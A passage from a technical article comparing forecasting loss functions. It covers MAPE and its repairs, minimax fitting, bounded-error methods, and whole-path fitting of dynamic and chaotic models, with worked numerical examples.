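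$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\;P\left(\frac{1}{k+1} < Y \le \frac{1}{k}\right) < \infty$$

If $Y$ can be negative, the same must hold for values just below zero. The sum divides the outcomes between 0 and 1 into slices. Dividing by an outcome in slice $k$ multiplies the error by a factor between $k$ and $k+1$, so the slice probabilities must shrink fast enough as $k$ grows to offset this. If either condition fails, every forecast except zero has an infinite expected MAPE.

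de Myttenaere and colleagues tested the condition on two cases, in which $\varepsilon$ is a small number:

- The probability of a value between 0 and $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$, as when every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The terms of the sum are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity. The best forecast is zero.
- The probability is $\varepsilon^2$, as for the larger of two such values. The terms are $(2k+1)/(k(k+1)^2)$, which shrink roughly like $2/k^2$, so the sum is finite. The best forecast is 0.5, while the mean is 0.67.

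The forecast that minimizes expected absolute percentage error is zero if halving $\varepsilon$ halves the probability of an outcome within $\varepsilon$ of zero, but positive if it quarters that probability. The daily asset values in Gneiting's simulation don't meet the condition for a positive best forecast.

Strictly, every normal distribution fails it too, because values close to zero always have some probability. This has no practical effect when the mean is far from zero. For demand with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the chance of a value below zero is about two in ten billion. But de Myttenaere and colleagues needed the absolute values of the data to stay above a fixed positive limit to prove that fitting with the MAPE finds the best possible forecasts as the number of observations grows.

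Zeros are common in real data. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* tried several forecasting methods on monthly returns of Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant. Both series include zeros, so the percentage errors were infinite or undefined. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) was the only measure the paper compared that worked for all three of its example series.

### Repairs that keep a percentage

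Some forecasting software leaves periods with no sales out of the MAPE. *Error measures* criticizes this because it treats a forecast of 1,000 for a day without sales as no worse than a forecast of 100. Leaving out these periods can also reverse the MAPE's bias toward low forecasts. For an item that sold 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5 units on five days, the best constant forecast by this measure is 5, with a MAPE of 0%. A shop that ordered 5 units for each day would buy 25 and sell 10.

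**Adding a constant to the divisor.** Dividing by the observed value plus a constant keeps the errors finite, but the forecast then depends on the constant. Suppose sales in the five months were 0, 2, 3, 4 and 20. A constant below about 1.3, such as 0.01 added only to prevent an error message, gives a forecast of 0 because the month without sales has more than half the weight. A constant between about 1.3 and 10 gives 2, and a larger one gives 3, the ordinary median.

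**Symmetric MAPE.** The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the observed value:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_t \frac{|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{(y_t + \hat{y}_t)/2}$$

With the symmetric MAPE, no error can exceed 200% for positive data. The M3 forecasting competition used it in place of the MAPE, which had been the main measure in an earlier competition.

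The sMAPE gives the same error to a forecast of half the observed value as to one of double it. If the observed value is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 67%. However, forecasts that are too low by some number of units score worse than those that are too high by the same number. *Error measures* gives the example of forecasts of 9 and 11 for an observed 10, which score 10.5% and 9.5%. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017) criticizes the sMAPE for this bias towards large forecasts. For the roll of the die, the forecast with the lowest sMAPE is 4, which is above the average. For a lognormal quantity, though, it is the median, which is well below the mean, so the sMAPE can lead to forecasts above or below the average depending on the distribution.

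The sMAPE doesn't solve the problem of zeros either. When the observed value is zero, every positive forecast scores 200%, so the zeros have no effect on which positive forecast is best. A forecast of zero for a day without sales gives 0/0. For the item that sold 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5, the best forecast is 0 if the software counts 0/0 as no error, and 5 if it leaves out the days without sales. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* found that the sMAPE can be negative when the data include negative values.

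The total absolute error divided by total sales is often called the **weighted MAPE**, or wMAPE. For a forecast of 3 in the original five months, it is 21/30, or 70%. It is undefined only if all sales are zero. Total sales are the same for every forecast, so the forecast with the lowest wMAPE is also the one with the lowest MAE, the median. The wMAPE therefore doesn't put extra weight on small values, but it has the same problem as the MAE with slow sellers, for which the median is often zero.

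The table compares the best constant forecast under each of these measures. The mean is there for comparison:

| Measure | 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 20 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, with 0/0 counted as 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MAPE without the zeros | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| MAPE with 1 added to the divisor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| sMAPE | 3 | 3 | 0 or 5 |
| Total absolute error over total sales | 3 | 3 | 0 |
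| Mean | 6 | 5.8 | 2 |

None of the repairs gives the mean for any of the three series. Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, argued that these shortcomings are becoming more serious as forecasts become more detailed. The article was a reply to Tichy (2023), whose *Time to Retire the MAPE* explains that retailers increasingly forecast each product in each shop on each day, where quantities are small and often zero.

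In 2025 the practitioners' journal Foresight ran a special feature on the sMAPE, in which Slawek Smyl proposed a "sparse-proof" version for series with many zeros. In a commentary on it, Kolassa called for simulations to find out what any error measure does in different situations, which is sensible given how much the forecasts in the table differ.

### The logarithm of forecast over actual

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, proposed replacing the percentage error with the logarithm of the ratio of the forecast to the observed value. Squaring it gives a loss that can be used for fitting:

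$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \left(\ln\frac{\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right)^2$$

This loss is equal for a forecast of twice the observed value and a forecast of half of it. Minimizing it is the same as fitting the logarithms of the data by squared error, so the best constant forecast is the exponential of the average logarithm, which is the geometric mean. For the five months, the product of the values is 480, and its fifth root, the geometric mean, is 3.44.

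In the growth example, the fit is the geometric mean of the ratios 2, 2, 2 and 1, which is 1.68. The forecasts for the next three months are 135, 226 and 381. The product of the ratios is the last value divided by the first, 80/10, so a typing error in any of the months in between has no effect on the fit. With the mistyped 200, which lowers both the MAE and MAPE fits to 0.2, this fit would still be 2. An error in the first or last value does change the fit.

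Tofallis ran simulations in which the noise multiplied the true value, so the scatter grew with the level. The MAPE systematically selected models whose predictions were too low, and the logarithmic measure was far better at choosing between models. That measure is best suited to multiplicative noise, and if the logarithm of the noise is normal, minimizing the squared logarithm is exactly maximum likelihood. The simulations are therefore good evidence for using the logarithmic measure on data of that kind, but weak evidence for using it when the noise stays the same size at every level.

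The geometric mean is never above the ordinary mean. Forecasting the geometric mean, 3.44, for each of the five months gives a total of 17, but the shop sold 30. If the data are lognormal, the modeller can correct the low forecast by multiplying it by $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$. The variance of the five logarithms is 0.99, so the corrected forecast is 5.6, close to the mean of 6. This correction assumes the data are lognormal, and five values are too few to establish that.

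The loss still can't be used with zeros, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but small values distort the fit less than they do under the MAPE. Changing the 1 to 0.1 lowers the fit from 3.44 to 2.17, whereas the MAPE fit falls to 0.1.

### When the MAPE is a sound choice

The downward bias depends on how uncertain the forecast is. For a lognormal quantity, the MAPE forecast falls short of the mean by these amounts:

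| $\sigma$ | Lowest possible MAPE | Shortfall from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 31% |
| 1 | 68% | 78% |

A forecaster whose MAPE is below 10% can mostly ignore the bias toward low forecasts, but at a MAPE of 40% the bias could seriously distort a budget. Forecasts of national electricity demand are usually in the first range, and forecasts of daily sales of one item in one shop are usually in the second. De Myttenaere and colleagues note that people often use the MAPE for quantities that stay well above zero, such as electricity consumption in a forecasting contest. They also recommend it in finance, where people measure gains and losses in relative terms, and for setting prices, since customers sometimes respond more to the percentage change than to the amount.

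The scale must also have a true zero. A miss of 1°C when the temperature is 10°C is an error of 10%, but the same miss in Fahrenheit is 1.8 degrees out of 50, or 3.6%. Rescaling each series to run from 0 to 1, as de Carvalho and colleagues did before calculating their errors, causes the same problem, because the percentages then depend on the lowest value in each series.

An experiment with share prices shows both the appeal of the MAPE and how hard it is to test. Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, trained neural networks to forecast the prices of 20 large US companies. They wanted a 10% move to count equally at any price, whereas under MSE a 10% error on a \$200 share counts 40,000 times as much as one on a \$1 share. On validation data, the network trained with the MAPE did better than the one trained with MSE on both measures:

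| Trained with | Validation MAPE | Validation MSE (millionths) | Training MSE (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 0.89% | 29 | 31 |
| MSE | 1.04% | 38 | 336 |

The last column gives reason to doubt the comparison. If the two networks had the same structure, the one trained with MSE should have had the lower MSE on the training data, yet its MSE was more than ten times higher. Its training must have stopped far from the best parameters, so the result may be due more to the training than to the loss. A second network trained with the MAPE had a validation MAPE of 0.97%, more than halfway from the first one's score to the MSE network's, and Wang and Zhang did not report how much results varied between runs. They also calculated the errors on scaled logarithms of the prices. Logarithms already make a 10% move the same size at every price, so dividing by the scaled value gives extra weight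 to low prices.

The choice of error measure may matter less for ranking forecasting methods than for fitting them. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* compared the common measures in a large empirical study and found only small differences in how they ranked methods. However, an average over many series can hide large differences on series with small or erratic values, where the MAPE causes the most problems.

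The MAPE is a reasonable loss, and easy to explain, when the data are well above zero, the errors are small and the harm an error does is proportional to its percentage size. If the forecasts have to add up to a total, dividing squared errors by a scale computed from past data makes errors comparable between series without lowering the forecasts.

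## Fitting to the worst error

The MAPE suits a user whose losses grow with the percentage size of each error. Minimax fitting, which minimizes the maximum squared error, is meant for users who lose little until an error passes some limit, and then lose a great deal. Krivulin (2020) traces the idea back to Laplace in *Using parameter elimination to solve discrete linear Chebyshev approximation problems*.

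### Why a few points decide the fit

In the growth example, the minimax fit is $g = 4/3$, where the residuals of the last two steps are 26.7 and −26.7. Raising $g$ would make the fourth residual larger in magnitude, and lowering it would do the same to the third, so no other $g$ gives a maximum error as small as 26.7.

The other steps don't affect $g$ as long as their residuals stay below that size. Sales in the second month were 20, but $g$ would still be 4/3 if they had been anything from 10 to 40.

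At least two residuals must tie for the largest absolute value at the best fit. If one residual were larger than all the others, a small change in $g$ would shrink it while it was still the largest, so the fit could still improve. A model with one parameter therefore has two tied residuals. A model with $p$ parameters usually has $p + 1$, because $p$ parameters can shrink up to $p$ residuals at once. A model with three parameters fitted to 1,000 months of data therefore usually depends on only four of those months.

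For a model with one parameter and output $g x_i$, Krivulin gives an exact formula for the smallest possible largest error:

$$\mu = \max_{i<k} \frac{|y_i x_k - y_k x_i|}{|x_i| + |x_k|}$$

Each fraction is the error that would remain if observations $i$ and $k$ were the only data. Any two of the doublings give zero, because $g = 2$ fits both exactly. Pairing the last step with each doubling in turn gives 8.9, 16 and 26.7. The last two steps are the hardest pair to fit, so their error of 26.7 is also the error for the whole series. Their errors are equal in size when $g$ = (80 + 80)/(40 + 80) = 4/3.

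### Finding the fit

With more parameters, software can find the minimax fit as a linear program, which is the problem of minimizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The trick is to treat the largest error as an extra unknown, $t$:

$$\text{minimize } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad -t \le y_i - \hat{y}_i \le t \ \text{ for every } i$$

In the growth example there are two unknowns, $g$ and $t$, and eight inequalities. The two that matter are

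$$80 - 40g \le t \qquad \text{and} \qquad 80g - 80 \le t$$

Doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives $80 \le 3t$, so $t$ is at least $80/3$, or about 26.7, whatever $g$ is. This proves that 4/3 is the best fit. Standard software produces a similar proof along with its answer.

The method requires the model's output to be linear in the parameters, as in a regression on price and season. It doesn't apply directly to a model that multiplies parameters together or raises them to powers.

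Gradient methods, which most software uses for complicated models, repeatedly move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. They work well on the MSE because its slope shrinks to zero as the fit approaches the minimum, so the moves get smaller. The slope of the largest absolute error doesn't shrink near its minimum at $g = 4/3$. It is −40 just below that point and +80 just above it.

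Suppose each move is 0.001 times the slope. Starting from 1.4, the method goes to 1.32, 1.36 and 1.28, then repeats those three values forever. Shrinking the moves over time stops the cycling but slows progress. Each move also uses only the observation that currently has the largest error. Training on small batches, as is usual for neural networks, creates another problem, because the largest error in a batch is usually not the largest in the whole data set.

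Lawson's alternative repeats a weighted least-squares fit, multiplying each observation's weight by the size of its latest residual after each fit. On the growth example, the first three fits are 1.247, 1.303 and 1.319, and later ones approach 1.333 as the weight gradually moves to the two tied steps.

### Outliers and the length of the data

For five months of sales of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the constant forecast with the smallest maximum squared error is the midrange, 10.5. If someone types 200 instead of 20, the midrange becomes 100.5. It moves by half of any change in the largest value, however much data there is. The mean and the midrange both have a breakdown point of zero, but with 1,000 months instead of five, the same mistake would move the mean by 0.18 and the midrange by 90.

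The largest error also depends on how much data there is. An extra observation can raise it but can't lower it, even if the model is refitted, because the new fit still has to cover all the old observations. The first four months alone have a midrange of 2.5 and a largest error of 1.5. Adding the fifth month raises the largest error to 9.5.

This happens even if the model is perfect and there are no outliers. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the median size of the largest error is 1.8 in 10 observations, 2.7 in 100 and 3.4 in 1,000. A model's largest error over 12 test months will therefore usually be smaller than its largest error over ten years of fitting data, and this difference is not evidence that it forecasts well. Largest errors are comparable only between models scored on the same observations, or at least on the same number of them.

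### How the fit improves with more data

Like squared and absolute error, the maximum error has a noise distribution for which it gives the maximum likelihood fit. The noise is uniform, meaning that every value between $-b$ and $b$ is equally likely and larger errors never occur. If all the residuals lie within these bounds, the probability density of the data is

$$L = \left(\frac{1}{2b}\right)^n$$

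If the noise is uniform between $-b$ and $b$, the likelihood is zero when any residual lies outside those bounds. When $b$ is unknown, the likelihood is highest for the smallest $b$ that covers every residual, and the minimax parameters are the ones that allow the smallest $b$. Yi and Neykov (2021), in *Non-asymptotic bounds for the ℓ∞ estimator in linear regression with uniform noise*, use this argument to motivate minimax fitting.

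For uniform noise on $[-b, b]$, the minimax fit is far more precise than least squares. With $n$ observations of a constant, the largest and smallest each lie about $2b/n$ inside their limits on average. The minimax fit is the midrange, and its error is half the difference between these two gaps, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, whereas the error of the mean shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *On convergence of some normalized extreme order statistics*, give the variance of the midrange as about $2b^2/n^2$. The variance of the mean is $b^2/(3n)$, so the midrange of 100 observations is as precise as the mean of about 1,700.

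Under Laplace noise, the midrange does not converge to the true value as the sample grows. Ivanov, Matsak and Polotskiy (2015), in *Extreme residuals in regression model. Minimax approach*, show that its error approaches a fixed distribution with nonzero spread. This happens because the gap between the largest Laplace error and the next largest has the same average size in a million observations as in a hundred. The midrange of a large sample is only about as precise as the mean of two or three observations.

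Normal noise falls between these cases. The condition that Ivanov and colleagues give for the fit to reach the true value holds for normal noise, because its tails thin out faster and faster. But their formulas imply that the variance of the midrange falls very slowly:

$$\text{variance of the midrange} \approx \frac{\pi^2 \sigma^2}{24 \ln n}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Halving the typical error requires quadrupling $\ln n$, for example by going from 100 observations to 100 million.

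The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate as a multiple of $\sigma$:

| Observations | Mean, any of the three noises | Midrange, uniform noise | Midrange, normal noise | Midrange, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00024 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000024 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Noise with heavier tails than Laplace noise can make the midrange less accurate as the sample grows. If the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls like a power of $x$, the largest errors grow so fast with sample size that the midrange gets further from the true value on average.

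Even when the noise is strictly bounded, the midrange is a good estimate only if some observations lie close to the bounds. Qiu and Zhang show that if the density of the noise near a bound is proportional to the distance from it raised to the power $r - 1$, the variance of the midrange shrinks like $n^{-2/r}$. This rate is faster than the mean's only if $r$ is below 2, as it is for uniform noise, which has $r = 1$. For triangular noise, which has $r = 2$, the two rates are equal, but the formula gives the midrange a variance 29% higher than the mean's.

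Qiu and Zhang also simulated 5,000 samples at each of several sizes up to 2,000. The midrange was much better than the mean for uniform noise and better for noise with $r = 1.5$. For noise with $r = 2.5$, they describe the midrange as slightly less efficient than the mean at larger sample sizes. Their formula implies a bigger difference, with the midrange's variance about 4.5 times the mean's at 2,000 observations.

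The fast rate for constant forecasts also holds for regression. Yi and Neykov prove that when the noise is uniform, the error in the parameters is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by $n$ for many kinds of input data. In their simulations, with 30 to 110 observations and 4 to 20 parameters, the average error was roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by $n$ for two of the three kinds of input.

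They also found that with many parameters and normally distributed inputs, the minimax fit is less precise than the best possible method, although that method is too slow to use in practice. They suggest that the minimax fit overfits, because its estimate of the noise bound can never be above the true bound and is often well below it.

For models with more candidate inputs than observations, Yi and Neykov added a penalty on the size of the parameters to the minimax fit and compared it with the lasso, which adds the same penalty to squared error. With uniform noise, 600 observations and 1,004 inputs, of which four mattered, the total error in the parameters was 1.06 for the minimax version and 1.53 for the lasso. Yi and Neykov chose the strength of each penalty by comparing the results with the true parameters, which are unknown for real data, so the advantage in practice may be different.

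### When the bound is known

Sometimes the modeller knows the bound on the errors before fitting. For example, a scale that rounds to the nearest kilogram adds an error of at most half a kilogram. Any parameter values that keep all the residuals within the bound are then possible, and under uniform noise they are all equally likely. Bounded-error estimation reports all of these values instead of picking one.

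In the growth example, suppose no error can exceed 30 units. The step from 40 to 80 requires $g$ to be at least 1.25, and the step from 80 to 80 requires it to be at most 1.375. The forecast for three months ahead can then be anywhere from 156 to 208 units. With a bound of 26.7, only $g = 4/3$ satisfies both limits.

With a bound of 20, no value of $g$ is possible, because the same two steps require it to be at least 1.5 and at most 1.25. Either the bound or the model is wrong, and here it is probably the model, since shops usually know how many units they sold. A known bound on measurement errors covers the residuals only if the model has no error or the modeller widens the bound to allow for model error.

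*On the choice of norms in system identification* (1996) shows that when noise is bounded, losses sensitive to the bounds can make the variance of the estimated parameters shrink an order of magnitude faster than smooth losses do. But for some bounded distributions, the same losses converge arbitrarily badly. Knowing the bound is therefore a good reason to limit the residuals to it, but minimizing the largest error is justified only if errors near the bound are common.

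### Tasks that suit the largest error

The maximum error suits three kinds of task:

- **Hard tolerances.** Yi and Neykov cite work on assembling aircraft fuselages from composite sections, which has to control the largest gap between the parts. If the tolerance differs from point to point, the modeller can divide each residual by its own tolerance, and the problem is still a linear program.
- **Measurements with known bounds.** Besides weighing, physicists have used minimax fits for the tracks of particles in detectors and for the binding energies of atomic nuclei. Krivulin notes that the fit can be useful even when the errors aren't uniform, if they are controlled and small compared with the observed values.
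- **Approximating a function without noise.** Mathematical software replaces functions such as the sine with polynomials, and its users need a guarantee for every input. A forecaster does something similar when replacing a slow simulation with a quick formula.

The last case avoids most of the problems described above, because data computed from a function contain no noise and, barring bugs, no outliers. Suppose we approximate $x^2$ with a straight line for $x$ between 0 and 1. The least-squares line is $x - 1/6$, and its largest error is 0.167, at both ends. The minimax line is $x - 1/8$, and its largest error is 0.125. That error occurs at three points, one more than the number of parameters in the line. The function is above the line at 0 and 1 and below it at 0.5.

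Most records of sales, cases or prices fit none of these descriptions. They have no known bound, and their largest values are often mistakes or one-off events. A business harmed mainly by large errors still has a reason to weight them more heavily, and several losses do so without depending entirely on the largest error.

### Compromises between the average and the worst error

The table compares compromises for the five months of sales. The last column is the best forecast if the 20 is mistyped as 200:

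| Loss | Best forecast | Largest error | MSE | Forecast with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 6 | 14 | 50 | 42 |
| Average of the three largest squared errors | 7.67 | 12.3 | 52.8 | 67.7 |
| Squared error, no error above 12 | 8 | 12 | 54 | None |
| Fourth power of the error | 9.15 | 10.8 | 59.9 | 78.8 |
| Eighth power of the error | 10.15 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 91.5 |
| Largest error | 10.5 | 9.5 | 70.25 | 100.5 |

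Raising the residuals to a power higher than 2 moves the forecast from the mean towards the midrange. A residual of 10 adds 10,000 times as much to the fourth-power loss as a residual of 1. These losses are smooth, so gradient methods can minimize them, although very high powers behave almost like the maximum error.

Unlike the midrange, the fourth-power fit settles on the true value at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate under all three kinds of noise. For a constant forecast and symmetric noise $e$, its large-sample variance is

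$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^6]}{9n\,(\mathbb{E}[e^2])^2}$$

The constant that minimizes the mean fourth power of the errors needs about 43 observations under uniform noise, 167 under normal noise and 1,000 under Laplace noise to match the precision of the mean of 100 observations.

Bounded noise alone doesn't make fitting to the worst error safe. *On the choice of norms in system identification* proves that among powers from 2 upwards, only the square is robust to every distribution within given bounds. Higher powers are almost flat near zero, so observations with small errors have little influence on the fit. Suppose 1% of the observations have an error of $+C$ or $-C$, with equal probability, and the rest have almost none. The fourth-power fit then has a variance about 1,100 times that of the mean, according to the asymptotic variance formula.

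**Average of the largest errors.** For the data in the table, a forecast of (1 + 2 + 20)/3 = 7.67 minimizes the average of the three largest squared errors, which come from the months with 1, 2 and 20 units. The best forecast is 6.5 for the average of the four largest and the mean for the average of all five. For the average of the two largest it is 10.5, the same as when minimizing the maximum.

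With more data, averaging a fixed share of the errors, such as the worst 10%, is better than averaging a fixed number. As the data grow, the average of the worst 10% approaches a constant if the noise isn't too heavy-tailed, so it is roughly comparable between long samples of different lengths. Under normal noise, the largest error isn't comparable in this way, however long the samples are. The fit still depends on the largest errors, though, so the mistyped 200 moves the forecast a long way.

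**Least squares with a cap.** The modeller can also minimize the MSE while keeping every error within a limit. With a limit of 12 units, the forecast for the five months has to lie between 8 and 13, so the fitted forecast is 8, the value closest to the mean of 6. A limit of 14 or more would have no effect, and the forecast would be 6.

A cap can reduce the largest error with only a small increase in MSE. In the growth example, the least-squares fit has a largest error of 30.1. Capping the error at 28 moves $g$ from 1.247 to 1.3 and raises the MSE from 395 to 401, or 1.5%. For a linear model, minimizing the MSE under a cap is a quadratic program, which standard software also solves reliably.

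Yi and Neykov analyse this method for uniform noise with a known bound. They prove that it has the fast $1/n$ rate of the minimax fit, and that its error is at worst of the same order as that of ordinary least squares. The guarantee depends on the bound being correct. With the mistyped 200, no forecast keeps every error below 12, so the software reports that the problem has no solution. This is more useful than a forecast of 100.5 because it prompts the modeller to look for the mistake.

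**A loss that rises to infinity at the bound.** Hjalmarsson (1998), in *Optimally robust system identification of systems subject to amplitude-bounded stochastic disturbances*, derived a smoother way to use a known bound, $C$. With the sign chosen so that lower is better, the loss for each residual $e$ is

$$-\log\cos\left(\frac{\pi e}{2C}\right)$$

This loss behaves like squared error for small residuals and grows without limit as the residual approaches $C$. Hjalmarsson proved that, in large samples, it gives the smallest worst-case variance over the noise distributions that stay within the bound. For the five months with $C = 12$, the forecast is 9.4, between the capped least-squares forecast and the midrange. Fitting with this loss requires a starting point that keeps every residual inside the bound, and the minimax fit provides one whenever one exists.

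## Models that run forward in time

The minimax fit in the growth example uses the previous month's true sales to forecast each month. A retailer who orders three months ahead does not have those figures yet, so the model has to use its own earlier forecasts instead, and its errors carry forward. Fitting the model the way it will run changes both the parameters and how much the choice of loss matters.

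### One step at a time or the whole path

In a whole-path fit from 10, the growth model gives $10g$, $10g^2$, $10g^3$ and $10g^4$, and the loss compares these with sales of 20, 40, 80 and 80. The four losses then give:

| Loss | One-step $g$ | Whole-path $g$ | Fitted path | Forecast three months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 1.247 | 1.747 | 17, 31, 53, 93 | 496 |
| MAE | 1.000 | 1.682 | 17, 28, 48, 80 | 381 |
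| MAPE | 2.000 | 1.691 | 17, 29, 48, 82 | 395 |
| Maximum squared error | 1.333 | 1.790 | 18, 32, 57, 103 | 589 |

The highest forecast is now about one and a half times the lowest, whereas the forecasts from the one-step fits differed by a factor of eight. When the model is fitted to the whole path, reaching 80 after four months requires a $g$ of 1.68, and matching each of the three earlier values requires a $g$ of 2. Every loss therefore gives a $g$ between 1.68 and 2, instead of between 1 and 2 as in the one-step fits.

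The one-step MSE fit, $g = 1.247$, does badly on this test. Its path reaches only 24 by the fifth month, and its whole-path MSE is 1,861, compared with 245 for $g = 1.747$.

The MAE fit again depends on a single observation. Near $g = 1.68$, a small increase in $g$ changes the last prediction by more than the other three combined, because the last prediction compounds $g$ four times. The fit therefore matches the last observation exactly, and $g$ is the fourth root of 8, which is also the geometric mean of the monthly ratios.

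Whole-path fits also depend heavily on the starting value. If the modeller treats it as a second parameter and fits all five months by MSE, the path starts at 18.2 instead of 10, $g$ falls to 1.49, and the forecast three months ahead falls to 296. A wrong first value has a similar effect. If sales double every month from 10 to 160 but someone types 20 for the first month, the whole-path MAE fit is 1.68, while the one-step MAE fit is still 2. A mistake in a later month distorts a whole-path fit less than a one-step fit, because the whole-path fit never uses that month's value as an input. With the second month mistyped as 200, the whole-path fits are 2 under MAE and about 2.02 under MSE, compared with 0.2 and 0.54 for the one-step fits.

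Between the two extremes, a modeller can fit forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead. For two steps, the model forecasts $10g^2$, $20g^2$ and $40g^2$ for outcomes of 40, 80 and 80. The MSE fits are:

| Steps ahead | Number of forecasts | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.247 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.574 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.687 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.682 |

Because the model is misspecified, the best $g$ depends on how far ahead it must forecast. Some forecasters fit a separate model for each horizon. In *Feature Matching in Time Series Modeling*, Xia and Tong (2011) propose a single fit that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors over all horizons up to $m$ steps. They would set $m = 1$ only with "complete faith in the model". They want to reproduce long-run features, such as the cycles in animal populations, more than to predict the short term. A shop that reorders every month from fresh figures cares more about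 short-term prediction, so a one-step fit suits it better.

None of these fits repairs the model. If sales stay at 80, the one-step MAE forecast will be right and all the whole-path forecasts will be several times too high.

### Noise in the inputs

Measurement error also biases one-step fits, and more data does not remove the bias. Suppose that a quantity is always 10, but each reading is 2 too high or 2 too low at random. The true growth factor is 1. The one-step MSE fit sets $g$ to the average product of neighbouring readings divided by the average squared reading. With unlimited data, the product averages 100 because the errors cancel, but the square averages 104, so $g$ is 100/104, or about 0.96. Run forward for twelve months from 10, the model forecasts 6.2, although the true value is still 10.

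McSharry and Smith, in *Better Nonlinear Models from Noisy Data*, worked out the same bias for the logistic map, a standard example of chaos:

$$x_{i+1} = 1 - a x_i^2$$

With $a = 2$, the values wander irregularly between −1 and 1 although the rule contains no randomness. McSharry and Smith assumed that every observation has some measurement noise and that the record is infinitely long. For normal noise with variance $\varepsilon^2$, the one-step least-squares estimate of $a$ is

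$$a_{LS} = 2 \times \frac{3 + 4\varepsilon^2}{3 + 24\varepsilon^2 + 24\varepsilon^4}$$

As in the example of the constant quantity, the noise affects the denominator more than the numerator. The estimate of $a$ is 1.94 when the noise's standard deviation is 10% of the signal's, about 1.765 at 20%, and 1.10 at 50%. With $a$ at 1.765, the model's path settles into a cycle of three repeating values, and at 1.10 it alternates between two, so neither model could have produced the irregular data.

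The bias comes from measurement noise, meaning errors in the record that don't affect the quantity itself. A whole-path fit suits this case because it never uses the noisy readings as inputs, except for the starting value if the modeller doesn't fit it. A one-step fit suits real shocks, which change the quantity. If a shop permanently loses customers one month, the next month starts from the lower figure, so that figure is the correct input. Most records contain both kinds of error, which is a good reason to try both fits and see how much they differ.

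### Chaos

Fitting the whole path fails when small errors grow. In the logistic map with $a = 2$, the gap between two nearby paths doubles at each step on average, so a starting error of one in a million becomes as large as the signal after about 20 steps. After that, a path computed with the correct $a$ and a slightly wrong starting value fits the data no better than one computed with a wrong $a$.

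Pisarenko and Sornette examined whole-path fitting of the same map with $a = 1.85$ in *On Statistical Methods of Parameter Estimation for Deterministically Chaotic Time-Series*. They state that even an error of $10^{-15}$ reaches full size after 20 steps. That is too fast, because an error in this map can grow by at most a factor of 3.7 per step and would typically need 50 steps or more. Their practical conclusion still holds, because real measurements are far less precise than that. They plotted the likelihood for 20 simulated observations and found a jagged surface with many valleys. Gradient methods stop in the nearest valley, so they had to search a grid of values instead.

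Their remedy is to cut the record into short segments, fit each one with its own starting value, and average the estimates of $a$. For 100 observations, 25 segments of four worked best. On 1,000 simulated records with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the estimates averaged 1.841 with a standard deviation of 0.039. McSharry and Smith's earlier method, which uses the long-run distribution of the model's values, gave estimates that averaged 1.816 with a standard deviation of 0.071. The comparison covers only one value of $a$ and two noise levels, but short segments are a sensible default for any system in which errors grow quickly.

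### When the timing is uncertain

Even with the right parameters, a forecaster can't be sure when or where an event will happen in a chaotic system. Suppose that a storm will bring 10 mm of rain on one of the next three days, each equally likely, and that the other two days will be dry. The best forecast for each day is 3.3 mm (the mean) under MSE, 0 mm (the median) under MAE and 5 mm (the midrange) under maximum squared error. MAPE is undefined because two of the days are dry.

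| Forecast for the three days | Expected MSE | Expected MAE | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 22.2 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 on one day, 0 on the others | 44.4 | 4.4 | 10 |

The last row is the only forecast that looks like the weather that will occur, but it has twice the expected MSE of the constant drizzle in the first row because of what meteorologists call the double penalty. Forecasting a storm for the wrong day adds 100 to the total squared error for the rain that didn't come and another 100 for the rain that wasn't in the forecast, while forecasting no storm adds only 100. The forecast of 3.3 mm a day has the correct total, so it would serve a reservoir manager, but it would never trigger a flood warning.

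Errors in position affect MSE in the same way as errors in timing. A forecast that puts a wave-shaped weather pattern of the right size in the wrong place has a higher MSE than one that omits the pattern if the displacement exceeds one sixth of the wavelength. That is about 33 km for a 200 km pattern but over 1,300 km for an 8,000 km one. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that a 50 km displacement produces 1,600 times as much squared error for the smaller pattern as for the larger. Its formula is an approximation for small displacements, and the exact ratio is about 1,300, but either ratio explains why fitting by MSE removes small features first.

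### Blurred weather maps

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show how much blurring MSE rewards. Measure outcomes as departures from the average, in units of their standard deviation. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the forecasts and $\rho$ their correlation with the outcomes. The expected squared error is

$$s^2 + 1 - 2s\rho$$

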